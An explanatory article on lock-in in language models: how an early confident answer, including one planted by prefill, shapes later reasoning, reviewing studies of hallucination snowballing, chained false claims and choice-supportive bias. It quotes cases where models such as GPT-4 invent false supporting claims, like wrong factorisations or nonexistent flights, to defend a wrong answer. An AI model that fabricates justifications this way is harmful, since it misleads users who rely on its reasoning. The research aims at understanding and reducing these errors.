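# How a language model's early confident statements bind its later reasoning

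## How a model's own words shape what it writes next

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes a response in small pieces and takes in everything it has written so far before it adds the next one. When a response opens with a confident wrong answer, the rest often defends that answer. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) attribute this to the opening itself, arguing that stating one false thing leads the model to produce more of them. Alternatively, the model may have favoured the wrong answer from the start, which would explain both the opening and the defence. Having the model hold back its answer will reduce mistakes if the opening causes them, but will only delay them if the model already favoured the wrong answer.

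### One token at a time

The small pieces are tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the process with the text "So long and thanks for". The model turns this text, its context, into a probability for each possible next token: 44 percent for "all", 33 percent for "the", 15 for "your", 8 for "that". The software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the context, and runs the model again on the longer text. For a prompt x and a response made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on up to y_T, the probability of the whole response is a product:

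P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁)

Every factor except the first is conditioned on the opening token y₁. If y₁ is "No", the model chooses every later word given that "No".

The model cannot delete. *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) treats this as the main structural weakness of the method, since an early error stays in place and may carry through the later steps. But a model can still write "Wait, that is wrong", and from then on the context holds both the error and the retraction. So the words are permanent and the answer need not be. (Some language models work differently. In masked diffusion models, which *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) examines, the model starts from blank positions and can fill in the answer before the reasoning that stands above it on the page. In a token-by-token model the order on the page is the order of production.)

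After a model writes an early "No", reasons for "no" become the more likely continuation, and this doesn't require pride or stubbornness. Developers first train language models to predict the next token in an enormous body of mostly human writing, and people who write "No" usually go on to say why not.

Because a model samples each token, the same prompt yields different responses on different runs, so a single response is weak evidence of how the model usually responds. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues for resampling, which means keeping the opening of a response (the prefix) fixed and having the model write the rest many times. Each version of the rest is called a continuation. The share of continuations that end at a given answer estimates that answer's probability given the prefix.

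### Chains of thought and prefills

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they give a final answer. The model then writes its answer with the reasoning already in its context, which is the reverse of an answer-first response. Developers train reasoning models, often by rewarding correct final answers, to write a long chain of thought before answering. The problem remains, though, because a chain of thought can also contain an early assertion, which here means any statement in the model's output that presents an answer or claim as settled. An example is "The answer must be 12, let me check".

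To study what an early assertion does, an experimenter has to control it. Experimenters usually do this with a prefill, which is text they place at the start of the model's response so that the model continues from it as if it had written it. Given the prefill "No, 97 is not a prime number, because", the model has to finish the sentence, although 97 is prime. Companies restrict prefilling on some of their products. Anthropic, which makes Claude, documented it as unavailable when Claude reasons at length before answering, and Agno's *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026) lists Claude 4.6 and later models as not supporting it at all. These restrictions don't apply to models whose weights anyone can download, because the experimenter controls the entire text.

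A prefill differs somewhat from the model's own words. The formula above treats tokens the model drew and tokens someone typed alike, but a token the model would hardly ever have drawn is a clue that the text may not be its own. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) argue that chat-trained models process inserted text differently from their own. Macar and colleagues warn that inserted sentences can understate an influence, since the model may ignore or correct a sentence that doesn't fit. A safer prefill is a wrong opening that the same model wrote on another run of the same question.

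### What "confident" can mean

Suppose a model writes "The capital of Australia is certainly Sydney" and, when asked how sure it is, says 95 percent. Just before naming the city, however, it gave "Sydney" a probability of 55 percent and "Canberra" 45 percent. People use the word "confidence" for the certainty of the wording, the figure the model reports, and the probability it assigns to a word, but these are three separate things.

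*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) scores the assertiveness of a model's wording from 0, for hesitant or non-committal phrasing, to 1, for phrasing that leaves no room for doubt. On this scale, "almost certain" ranks above "very good chance". A stated percentage is a number the model gives when a user or researcher asks for one. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, for instance, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ask for a score from 0 to 10 and divide it by ten.

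The probability the model gives an option never appears in the text. A researcher with access to the model reads it from the next-token distribution, keeping only the tokens that stand for the permitted answers and rescaling them to add up to one. For yes-or-no questions Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, write it as a log-odds score:

δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

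A δ of zero means an even split, and a δ of 2 means about 88 percent for "yes".

A model generates its wording and stated percentages like any other text, and *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that they may reflect a learned style of communication more than the model's actual state. Wording, stated percentages and internal confidence are all different from calibration, which is agreement between confidence and the actual rate of being right. If a model's stated and internal confidence are both 95 percent but it gets 60 in 100 answers right, it is consistent but badly calibrated.

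As a model writes the rest of a response, its earlier wording and any confidence level it stated as a number are still in the context, but the probability it gave each token is not. A "Sydney" sampled at 55 percent is the same token as a "Sydney" sampled at 99 percent. The model could in principle work out the odds again from the question, but it is continuing from a sentence that states the answer without qualification.

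### Lock-in as a difference between two interventions

Lock-in is the causal effect of an earlier assertion on later output. For an answer a:

lock-in = P(final answer is a, when a is written early) − P(final answer is a, when nothing is written early)

Both terms describe interventions, in which the experimenter sets the opening instead of letting the model write it. Differences of this kind are standard in causal analysis, where they are called average treatment effects. *Written Once, Read Differently* (Armstrong, 2026) uses a similar measure. It sets a model's first answer to Yes or to No, keeps every other token identical, and measures how far the log-odds of a later answer move. Comparing Yes with No combines the effects of both words. The question about early mistakes needs the effect of one answer alone, which can be measured by comparing that answer with a blank opening.

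In an invented example, a model reasons through 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 20 wrong when nothing is written at the start of its response. When the experimenter starts each response with the wrong answer, the model gets 50 wrong. Lock-in is the difference between the two error rates, 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30, or 30 percentage points. Someone who saw only the second run would blame the opening for all 50 errors, although the model makes 20 without it. The recovery rate, the share of continuations from a wrong prefix that still reach the correct answer, is 50 percent here. It also has to be compared with the first run, because if the model had gotten 50 wrong with a blank opening, the recovery rate would be the same but lock-in would be zero.

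Each question needs many continuations in each arm, because a single continuation is only one sample of what the model might write. Both arms should also leave the model equal room to reason after the opening. If the early answer also shortens the reasoning, the difference between the arms reflects both the influence of the opening words and the effect of less reasoning.

### Why ordinary responses mislead

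It is tempting to skip the intervention, collect a pile of ordinary responses, and compare those that opened with a wrong answer with those that went straight into reasoning. The trouble is difficulty. Hard questions produce early errors, and they also produce late ones. Take another invented set of 100 responses, in which the opening has no effect whatever:

| Questions | Opened with a wrong answer | Of these, ended wrong | Opened with reasoning | Of these, ended wrong |
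|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 1 | 40 | 4 |
| Hard | 40 | 24 | 10 | 6 |
| All | 50 | 25 | 50 | 10 |

The model ends wrong on 10 percent of easy questions and 60 percent of hard ones, whichever way it opened. The bottom row, which combines easy and hard questions, still shows 50 percent for one opening and 20 percent for the other. This is the same 30-point gap as in the experiment above, even though lock-in is zero here.

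Sorting the questions by difficulty helps. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) does this for a related problem, comparing chains of thought within difficulty levels and also among responses to the same question. The same-question comparison is much stronger. For a fixed prompt, the model's computation before the first token is identical on every run, and the token is chosen by chance alone. Grouping many responses by their first token is therefore as good as a randomised experiment. This doesn't work when the assertion comes several sentences in, because the responses already differ by then, and whatever led one of them to the wrong assertion may also lead it to the wrong conclusion. It also doesn't work for an answer the model almost never opens with. In those cases, the experimenter needs a prefill.

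### Four explanations and their predictions

A model may open with a wrong answer and end with the same one for several reasons. The written words may have caused the later defence, or an internal preference may have caused both the opening and the ending. The model may also have copied its earlier answer or reasonably treated it as evidence. The lock-in formula distinguishes only the internal preference from the other explanations. Lock-in is zero if the preference alone caused the repetition and positive under any of the others, which take further experiments to tell apart.

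**An internal preference causes both the early answer and the final one.** Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, describe this structure as a common cause, in which the written reasoning explains an answer the model already favoured but does not produce it. If so, deleting the early answer should leave the final answer unchanged, and a model given a different answer at the start should drift back to the one it would have given anyway. The preference should also be measurable, as a lopsided δ, before any answer appears in the text. A lopsided δ would not prove the case, though, because the model's words can still add to an existing preference. Asking the model why it answered as it did doesn't help, because the question changes the context and the reply may be a rationale made up after the answer was written (*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, 2026).

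**The written words cause the defence.** If this account is right, the wrong answer should become more likely once it is written, even on questions where the model hardly ever chooses it unprompted, and the increase should vanish when the experimenter removes the answer before the model continues. The increase should also be larger when the answer is in the model's own response than when it is in a user's message, because a claim in the response needs support in the next sentence and a claim in a user's message does not. The defence should also contain new supporting claims, including some that the model rejects in a fresh conversation. Those false claims would not be enough to confirm this account, because a model with a prior lean towards "97 is not prime" would also have to make up factors.

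A model may end with the answer it began with because it copies that answer. Transformers, the networks underlying nearly all current language models, contain components that do something close to this. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes parts of the network that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. If copying is the explanation, the final answer should repeat the early one even where the reasoning in between points elsewhere, and it should hardly matter whether the model or the user wrote the early answer. Rewording the answer is a poor test, because *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) describes components that copy meanings as well as exact tokens. A better test is a follow-up question where repeating the earlier answer would contradict it. Suppose the model opens with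 "Yes" to "Is 91 prime?" (it isn't; 91 is 7 × 13) and is then asked whether 91 has a divisor other than 1 and itself. Copying would produce "Yes", but consistency with the earlier claim requires "No".

**The model treats its earlier answer as evidence.** This can be sensible. If the earlier answer came from a calculation that is no longer in the context, it carries information the model now has no other way to get. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) proposes the right standard for such cases, which is to judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, not by whether the new answer turns out to be correct.

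*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how a model can mistake its own guess for knowledge. In the paper's example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. A model learns from the records of an expert who knew where the prize was and always opened that box, so in the records the opened box always contains the prize. The model then has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It picks a box at random and, applying what it learned, predicts with certainty that whichever box it picked contains the prize. The correct probability is still one half, because a random pick gives no information about what is in the boxes.

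If a model treats its earlier answer as evidence, it should weight that answer by the reliability of its source. The weight should be zero when the prompt says the answer was chosen by coin flip, and it should be the same for another person's answer of equal quality. Better evidence should outweigh the earlier answer by a predictable amount. Suppose a model's quick first answers to yes-or-no questions are right 80 percent of the time (odds of 4 to 1), its step-by-step reasoning is right 90 percent of the time (9 to 1), and the errors of the two are independent. When they disagree, the odds are 9 to 4 that the reasoning is right, or about 69 percent. A model that still ends at its first answer in most of these cases is giving that answer more weight than its reliability justifies.

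## Wrong yes-or-no answers and the false claims that defend them

In the spring of 2023, GPT-4 answered "No" when asked whether 9677 is prime, claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677. The number is prime, and 13 × 745 is 9685. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 in a new session whether 13 divides 9677, it answered no. They named this pattern hallucination snowballing. After making one false statement, a model makes further false claims to support it, including some that it can identify as false when asked about them separately.

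### Three sets of 500 questions

The example comes from a test of GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. In one set of 500 questions, the models had to say whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and every number was. In another, they had to say whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and none had. In the third, they were given twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities and had to say whether a series of flights leads from one city to another, and none did. Zhang and colleagues kept the correct answer the same throughout each set so that a model would need a specific, checkable claim to justify a wrong answer: a pair of factors, a senator's name, or a flight that isn't on the list.

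The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 95.67 percent of GPT-4's responses and 98.40 percent of ChatGPT's. Whenever either model was wrong, it went on to justify its answer. The researchers turned the false claim in the justification into a question and asked the same model in a new session, without the original answer in the context.

| Set (correct answer) | ChatGPT: wrong answers | Of these, false claim rejected later | GPT-4: wrong answers | Of these, false claim rejected later |
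|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primes (Yes) | 339 | 125 (37%) | 374 | 346 (93%) |
| Senators (No) | 153 | 98 (64%) | 435 | 323 (74%) |
| Flights (No) | 410 | 396 (97%) | 442 | 417 (94%) |

The paper's headline rates, 67 percent for ChatGPT and 87 percent for GPT-4, are averages over the three sets. For ChatGPT on the senator set, the paper reports 68.6 percent, but its count of 98 out of 153 is 64 percent. ChatGPT's rates varied widely between sets. It rejected nearly all of its invented flights but only 37 percent of its false factorisations. It accepted the rest even with no earlier answer to defend, so those errors look like ordinary bad arithmetic.

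### One step for a problem that needs several

A transformer runs the same fixed stack of layers for every token, so the first word of a response gets no more computation on a hard question than on an easy one. But tracing a route means following one flight after another. Zhang and colleagues cite a theorem by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, which shows that a transformer of bounded numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ in a single generation step. These are roughly the problems that can be solved in a fixed number of rounds of parallel work, however long the input is. Under standard conjectures, route-finding and primality testing both lie outside this class. A model that opens with "Yes" or "No" on such a question answers before it has done the work, so it will sometimes be wrong.

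The theorem explains less than it seems to. It applies only above a certain problem size, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote, and there are only about 2,100 primes between 1,000 and 20,000, few enough for a model to memorise. Answering the senator questions requires searching through remembered facts, which the theorem doesn't cover. A shortage of computation also can't explain why GPT-4 did worse than chance, getting 83 percent of the questions wrong rather than 50.

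A default answer, given whatever the question, would explain this. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* re-examined a different test that also used 500 primes from this range, and added 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 answered "prime" for almost every number, prime or not, and the June version answered "composite". On a test with only primes, the March version would score near 100 percent and the June version near zero, though neither can tell a prime from a composite. In the snowballing study, too, every question in a set has the same correct answer, so the error rates may mostly reflect the model's default that month. When Zhang and colleagues reran the questions in March 2024, GPT-4's error rate on primes had risen from 75 to 99 percent, and its error rate on senators had fallen from 87 to 53 percent.

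### Reasoning before answering

The obvious remedy is to have the model reason before it answers. When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to each question, the average error rate fell from 60 to 9 percent for ChatGPT and from 83 to 4 percent for GPT-4. With this prompt, both models got every senator question right.

Some of this improvement may come from a change in the default answer. The prompts in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* also asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the March GPT-4 would list the divisors it should try, skip the divisions, and declare the number prime, even when it was composite. The drop in GPT-4's error rate on primes from 75 to 7 percent could therefore be partly a switch from "not prime" to "prime", and a test set without composites can't distinguish that switch from better reasoning. Zhang and colleagues noticed that some of the correct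 answers rested on invalid reasoning.

The number of snowballed errors fell steeply, from 1,086 to 55 for GPT-4, but snowballing persisted in the errors that remained. GPT-4 still made 58 mistakes over the 1,500 questions, and in 55 of them it supported a false statement with a claim it rejected elsewhere. ChatGPT did so in 123 of its 141 mistakes. The first error now came in the middle of the reasoning. In one flight problem, ChatGPT wrote that there were three flights out of city E when there were two, listed a nonexistent flight to city C as the third, and used that flight in its next step. In a separate session it correctly said that the flight did not exist.

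The step-by-step prompt did not always help. The 2024 version of the paper added an open model, LLaMA-2-70B-chat, whose error rate was 67 percent with or without the prompt. It also added questions that combine three problems, such as three numbers to test or three pairs of cities to connect. Even with the prompt, ChatGPT got 60 percent of these questions wrong and GPT-4 got 57 percent wrong, and the models often went back to stating an answer before working it out.

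Beam search keeps several candidate responses going (ten in this case) and picks the most probable one overall, so it could in principle recover from a bad first word. On LLaMA-2, it reduced errors on questions about primes but increased them on questions about senators, and the average error rate was unchanged.

These results don't measure lock-in, because the step-by-step prompt removes the early answer and adds reasoning at the same time. GPT-4's 80-point improvement combines the effects of both changes.

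### Was the first word a cause or a symptom?

Zhang and colleagues observed the model's first word but did not set it, so an internal preference for "No" could have produced both that word and everything after it.

Their temperature experiment gives some idea of how strong that preference was. Temperature controls how often the model picks a token other than the most probable one. At temperature 0 it always picks the most probable token, and GPT-4 got 83 percent of the questions wrong. At 0.9, where the draws follow the model's own probabilities closely, it still got about 82 percent wrong. If the wrong word had typically led by only 55 to 45, random draws would have reduced the error rate to about 53 percent. On the questions it got wrong at temperature 0, GPT-4 must have given the wrong answer an average probability of at least about 88 percent. That minimum assumes it was evenly split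 on every question it got right, and any other assumption raises the figure. So GPT-4 leaned heavily towards the wrong answer on those questions before it had written anything. How much the word "No" added to that lean is unknown.

A model that answers wrongly has sometimes given substantial probability to a first token that could begin the right answer. In *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) examined the first-token probabilities of nine open chat models on short factual questions. In 16 to 47 percent of wrong answers, tokens that could begin the right answer had at least a fifth of the probability. The share was lowest in the smallest models and highest in a 70-billion-parameter one. These figures overstate how often the model came close to answering correctly, because in about four-fifths of these cases it did choose such a token and went wrong afterwards.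 It wrote "Adam Levine" for "Adam Smith", for example, and a shared first name is weak evidence that it knew the answer. In the other cases, which made up 3 to 10 percent of all errors, the model chose a wrong first token over the right one.

In those cases the wrong token's average probability rose with model size, from 31 to 57 percent across the Qwen chat models. In base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions, it stayed near 30 percent at every size. The larger chat models' greater confidence in their wrong openings makes lock-in harder to detect by observation alone.

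### What the separate session tested

Zhang and colleagues put each false claim to the model in the new session as a question whose right answer was "No", such as whether 13 divides 9677 or whether there is a flight from K to G. (For senators there was also a question about the state, to which the right answer could be "Yes".) A model that answers "No" to every such short question would score 100 percent. For divisibility this would even be a sensible guess, since 13 divides only one whole number in thirteen. Asking about true claims as well, such as whether 13 divides 9685, would test whether the model accepts those. Zhang and colleagues report no such control.

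Some of their results suggest that the models weren't simply answering "No" to everything. ChatGPT accepted most of its own false factors in 2023. GPT-4 correctly confirmed that John P. Hale had represented New Hampshire and denied that he had attended the University of Pennsylvania, but it wrongly confirmed that another senator, Willis Smith, had gone to Dartmouth. In the March 2024 rerun, though, GPT-3.5 rejected 99 percent of its false factorisations, up from 37 percent, and called 95 percent of the primes composite, up from 68 percent. A growing tendency to say "No" would explain both changes, while better arithmetic would explain only the first.

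*Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (2025) included true statements as well as false ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote true statements into false ones and then classified statements as true or false. It identified 58.2 percent of the false ones when it reasoned first and 21.9 percent when it didn't. These rates can't be used to correct the earlier ones, because deliberate rewrites differ from factors invented to back up an answer. But they show how much recognition depends on how the model checks.

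Even genuine recognition would not establish lock-in, because the model might have concluded that 9677 is not prime without that opening. The opening almost certainly did cause the false factors, in the sense that a model that had written "Yes, 9677 is prime" would have had no reason to list any.

### Planting the first error

Zhong (2024) inserted a hallucination earlier in the context of models that answer questions about images, and found that the performance of open models fell by at least 31 percent.

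Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, found that errors in a first sentence had almost no effect on the accuracy of later facts. They had GPT-4o write short biographies, took the first sentence of each, and made a second version with altered facts, changing Harrison Ford's date of birth, for example, from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. GPT-4o then continued from both versions. Of the later facts, 90.79 percent were correct after the original sentence and 91.17 percent after the altered one. Accuracy was slightly lower after the altered version only in the biography's second sentence, at 91.50 percent compared with 92.01 percent.

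This design is better because the experimenters set the opening. But the rest of a biography can be accurate even if it wrongly says Ford was born in 1943, whereas the claim that 9677 is not prime can be supported only by inventing factors. The change was also mild, since 83 percent of the facts in the altered first sentences were still correct. The result fits the idea that an early error spreads when the next sentences have to support it, and it counts against the broader idea that any early error makes a model less truthful from then on.

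Another explanation, from Zhao and colleagues, is that long answers get worse towards the end because the model runs out of facts it reproduces reliably and moves on to ones it reproduces less reliably. When they asked for 400 words on two topics instead of one, the share of correct facts rose by 2 to 3 percentage points.

### Chains of false claims in larger models

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, argues that snowballing gets worse as models grow. The analysis compares a model M with a stronger model S, usually a larger one from the same family. For each candidate next token x, the disagreement between them is

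D(x) = log p_M(x) − log p_S(x)

and its average square, weighted by M's own probabilities, splits exactly into two parts:

average of D² = (average of D)² + variance of D

Chakrabarti calls the average of D the bias and its variance the risk. Suppose M gives "Sydney" and "Canberra" 50 percent each as the capital of Australia, while S gives them 20 and 80 percent. Then D is 0.92 for "Sydney" and −0.47 for "Canberra", so the bias is 0.22 and the risk is 0.48. The square of the bias is 0.05, so risk makes up nine-tenths of the total. When the risk is high, D varies a lot depending on which token the software happens to draw.

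At the start of the first false claim in a long answer, bias, risk and the model's own uncertainty all jump. The uncertainty falls halfway back within one token, but the risk takes three to five. In between, the model continues confidently where the stronger model would often have written something different.

To see whether false claims come in chains, Chakrabarti had Qwen3 models of four sizes write long factual answers and used Claude with web search to label each claim. The chance of a false claim after another false claim was 1.08 times the chance after a true one in the smallest model, and 1.71 times in the largest. These ratios come only from answers that contain both true and false claims, which removes topics the model knows nothing about. The underlying rates come from the same answers:

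| Model size (parameters) | False after a true claim | False after a false claim | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.74 | 0.80 | 1.08 | 0.06 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.48 | 0.68 | 1.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 billion | 0.39 | 0.60 | 1.54 | 0.21 |
| 8 billion | 0.29 | 0.50 | 1.71 | 0.21 |

The difference grows only between the two smallest models. The smallest model is wrong so often after a true claim that its error rate has little room to rise after a false one. From 1.7 billion parameters upward, the difference stays at about 20 points, but the ratio rises because larger models make fewer false claims after true ones. The odds ratio, which is less sensitive to this, goes from 1.4 to 2.3 and then only to about 2.4. These figures support chaining in models of every size, but they hardly support the claim that it keeps getting stronger as models grow.

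The paper's title can be misread in a similar way. The false-claim rate rises proportionally more over an answer in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model than in the smallest one, but the larger model is still more accurate at the end of its answers than the smallest is at the start. In the smallest model, about 63 percent of claims are false at the start of an answer, and the rate rises by a relative 14 percent, to roughly 72 percent, towards the end. In the larger model, it starts at 11 percent and rises by a relative 153 percent, to roughly 28 percent.

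The chains also don't establish that one false claim causes the next. For the 8-billion model, the difference is 0.21 in mixed answers and 0.42 across all answers, so the topic alone accounted for about half of the 0.42. Difficulty also varies within an answer, as when a biography moves from a well-known career to an obscure childhood, and this would cluster false claims even if none influenced another. The difference between the two rates is roughly the correlation between neighbouring claims, which Zhao and colleagues measured at about 0.1 in GPT-4o after subtracting each response's own error rate.

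### Reducing the risk with a stronger model

Chakrabarti also intervened as the weaker model generated its answers, using the stronger model to score its candidate tokens. Wherever the weaker model gave unusually low probability to the token the stronger model ranked highest, the software adjusted the probabilities over the next couple of tokens to reduce the variance of D while keeping its average fixed. In six models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, the share of false claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35 to 74 percent. In Qwen3-8B, it fell from 35 to 13 percent. The answers stayed the same length and made about as many claims.

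Increasing the variance brought no such improvement in the four Qwen and OLMo models, so merely disturbing the text wasn't enough. The largest reduction, 74 percent, was in a Llama model for which this control failed, because a technical limit made the variance fall instead of rise. The exact percentages are unreliable because Chakrabarti picked the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and because the Qwen and OLMo tests used only about 20 answers per model.

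The experiment doesn't measure lock-in, because it leaves the earlier false claim in place and changes how the model samples the tokens after it. A second version comes closer by adjusting only the words between one false claim and the next, and it prevented 21 to 60 percent of the second false claims. But Chakrabarti selected cases in which the second claim was false without the adjustment, so resampling alone could only reduce the number of false claims, and no control arm resampled without the adjustment. By the rates in the table, Qwen3-8B follows a false claim with a true one half the time without any adjustment, and the adjustment prevented 33 to 39 percent of its second false claims.

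The need for a stronger model also limits the result in other ways. The stronger model can be wrong, so disagreeing with it isn't always an error. The method can't be used on the strongest model available, because there is no stronger model to compare it with. And anyone who can run the stronger model at every step could ask it the question directly, which is why Chakrabarti presents the reduction as an upper limit rather than a usable method. The claim that risk is invisible to the model is also partly true by definition, because risk depends on another model's probabilities. But semantic entropy, a detector that flags a claim when the model's repeated answers disagree about it, provides some independent evidence. Its scores were about 30 percent lower for false claims that followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a chain.

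All of these models ran with their reasoning mode switched off, and none had more than 32 billion parameters. The nearest comparison for larger and newer models is *PHRBench* (2026), which gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 460 science and programming questions, each with either a true or a false passage added. The false passages lowered accuracy by 7.7 points on average and by 16.9 in GPT-5.2, whose responses averaged about 45 tokens and so contained little visible reasoning. In several families, larger models lost more points, partly because they had more correct answers to lose. Qwen2.5 lost 4 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 8 at 72 billion, about 15 percent of its correct answers in both cases. These results show that recent models still build on false premises, but the false passages were part of the question, so the results don't show whether models would hold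 on more firmly to a false premise they had written themselves.

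## Hiding a model's first answer from it

A language model has no memory of a conversation beyond the text in its context. An experimenter can therefore ask it a question, delete its answer and ask again, and the model will answer as if for the first time. If the model keeps its first answer more often when that answer is still visible, seeing the answer caused the difference. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues ran this comparison on five models in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), which appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

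### One question, asked twice

Each of the main questions had two options for a city's latitude, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The wrong option was 50 percent above or below the true figure. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, had to reply in a fixed form, such as "My answer is b", with no reasoning. It got about three-quarters of the questions right.

The second prompt repeated the question and the model's reply, but in half the conditions the researchers replaced the letter in the reply with "xx". The prompt then described a second language model, the adviser, and stated its accuracy, from 50 to 100 percent in steps of ten. The researchers invented the adviser and wrote its answers to fit each condition. It agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or had its answer replaced by "xx". Finally, the prompt invited the model to change its original answer.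 The first answer was either shown or hidden, so with three kinds of advice and six accuracies there were 36 conditions, and Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each.

This comparison is close to an ideal measurement of lock-in, because both arms have the same question, first answer and room to reason.

Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence without asking for it. After the words "My answer is:", the model gives each letter a raw score, x, and the researchers converted the scores into a confidence level:

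confidence in a = exp(x_a / τ) / (exp(x_a / τ) + exp(x_b / τ))

With τ at 1, the confidence is the model's own probability for the letter. Those probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers set τ to 3.3, the value that best matched confidence to accuracy on 40,000 other questions. A raw probability of 99 percent then becomes a confidence of 80 percent. Reading the scores adds nothing to the context, so the first confidence measurement can't influence the second answer, whereas a human participant would remember having answered.

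### Fewer changes of mind

Gemma's final answer differed from its first in 32.5 percent of cases when the first answer was hidden and 13.1 percent when it was visible. Both figures are averages over three conditions, in which the adviser disagreed, agreed or gave no advice. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma switched in 85.0 percent of cases with its answer hidden and 39.2 percent with it visible, a lock-in of 46 percentage points. When there was no advice, Gemma never switched with its answer visible. With its answer hidden, it must have switched about one time in eight, since it hardly ever switched after agreeing advice and the three conditions average 32.5 percent.

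The model's confidence in its first answer was also 0.21 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when that answer was visible. Kumaran and colleagues call the combination a choice-supportive bias. The term comes from research on people and means being more confident in an option, and reluctant to leave it, because one has already chosen it.

When Gemma received no advice and couldn't see its first answer, its final confidence almost exactly matched its initial confidence, but with the answer visible, it was 0.21 too high. The higher confidence is a mistake, because the first answer contains nothing the model couldn't work out again from the question. A model makes the same error in the box example from Ortega and colleagues, where it treats its own random pick as evidence of where the prize is.

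The lock-in from seeing its first answer was largest when Gemma's initial confidence was lowest. With the answer hidden and no advice, Gemma switched steadily less often as its initial confidence rose. With the answer visible, it never switched at any level of confidence.

At the other extreme, a model makes some errors every time. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, collected 81 wrong answers that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, had repeated when asked again. Starting a fresh chat, which removes the earlier answer, corrected none of them. The earlier answer can't be sustaining these errors, because the model makes them without it. But Tran selected them for their persistence, so they provide little evidence about errors a model makes only some of the time.

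Most first answers in the main latitude results were right, so keeping them often helped. Kumaran and colleagues also tested Gemma on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, with four options each. Gemma got only 40.5 percent of these right, so most of the first answers shown to it were wrong. In a statistical model fitted to the results, a visible answer still raised Gemma's confidence and reduced switching. The same statistical model, without refitting, also predicted Gemma's behaviour on grade-school mathematics problems.

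Three other models showed the effect on latitude questions:

| Model | Reduction in switching when the answer is visible, all advice (points) | Switched after opposing advice, answer hidden | Switched after opposing advice, answer visible | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 | 85.0% | 39.2% | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 | 73.8% | 39.2% | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 87.9% | 83.8% | 0.14 |
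| o1-preview | 24.5 | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measured |

GPT-4o behaved differently from the other models. Without advice, it switched in 35.2 percent of cases when its answer was hidden and 0.7 percent when it was visible, a larger effect than Gemma's. But when an adviser disagreed, seeing its own answer made hardly any difference. Overall, seeing the first answer reduced switching most in o1-preview, an early reasoning model, so the effect isn't limited to models that answer immediately. That result comes from only 150 questions per condition, though, and reasoning may not help much in recalling a latitude. The fifth model, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek chat model, switched more often when the adviser agreed with it than when the adviser disagreed, and the researchers didn't analyze it further. All five models date from early 2025 or before.

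### Three controls

Gemma evidently still uses the question when its first answer is visible, rather than simply copying that answer's letter. Kumaran and colleagues tested this with a task Gemma never gets wrong, picking the even number out of two. When they replaced its first answer with the wrong one, Gemma abandoned the planted answer in 74.5 percent of cases. When its own correct answer was visible, it switched in only 8.8 percent.

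This rules out blind copying, but a weaker tendency to repeat the earlier letter could have no effect on a trivial question and still determine the answer to a difficult one. Gemma also kept the planted answer about a quarter of the time, on a task it otherwise does perfectly. Lock-in to a wrong answer could explain this, but so could the advice included in a third of the trials, which named the wrong number.

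In the second control, the researchers tested whether the bias arises because text in the context outweighs knowledge the model has to recall from training. They invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed all their latitudes in the prompt, so that the evidence and the first answer were both in the context. Gemma switched its answer in 33.2 percent of cases when its first answer was hidden and 17.2 percent when it was visible. According to the paper's main text, this effect is no different in size from the original one, but according to a figure caption it is significantly smaller. The effect is substantial either way, so competition between context and recalled knowledge can explain at most a small part of the bias.

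In the third control, the prompt attributed the visible answer to another language model of similar size, and the effect disappeared. Gemma switched in 31.3 percent of cases with the answer hidden and 33.2 percent with it visible. The published prompt changes only the user's second message, so the answer letter seems to have stayed in the model's own turn. If so, this control is better evidence against copying than the even-number test, because the text available to copy was the same.

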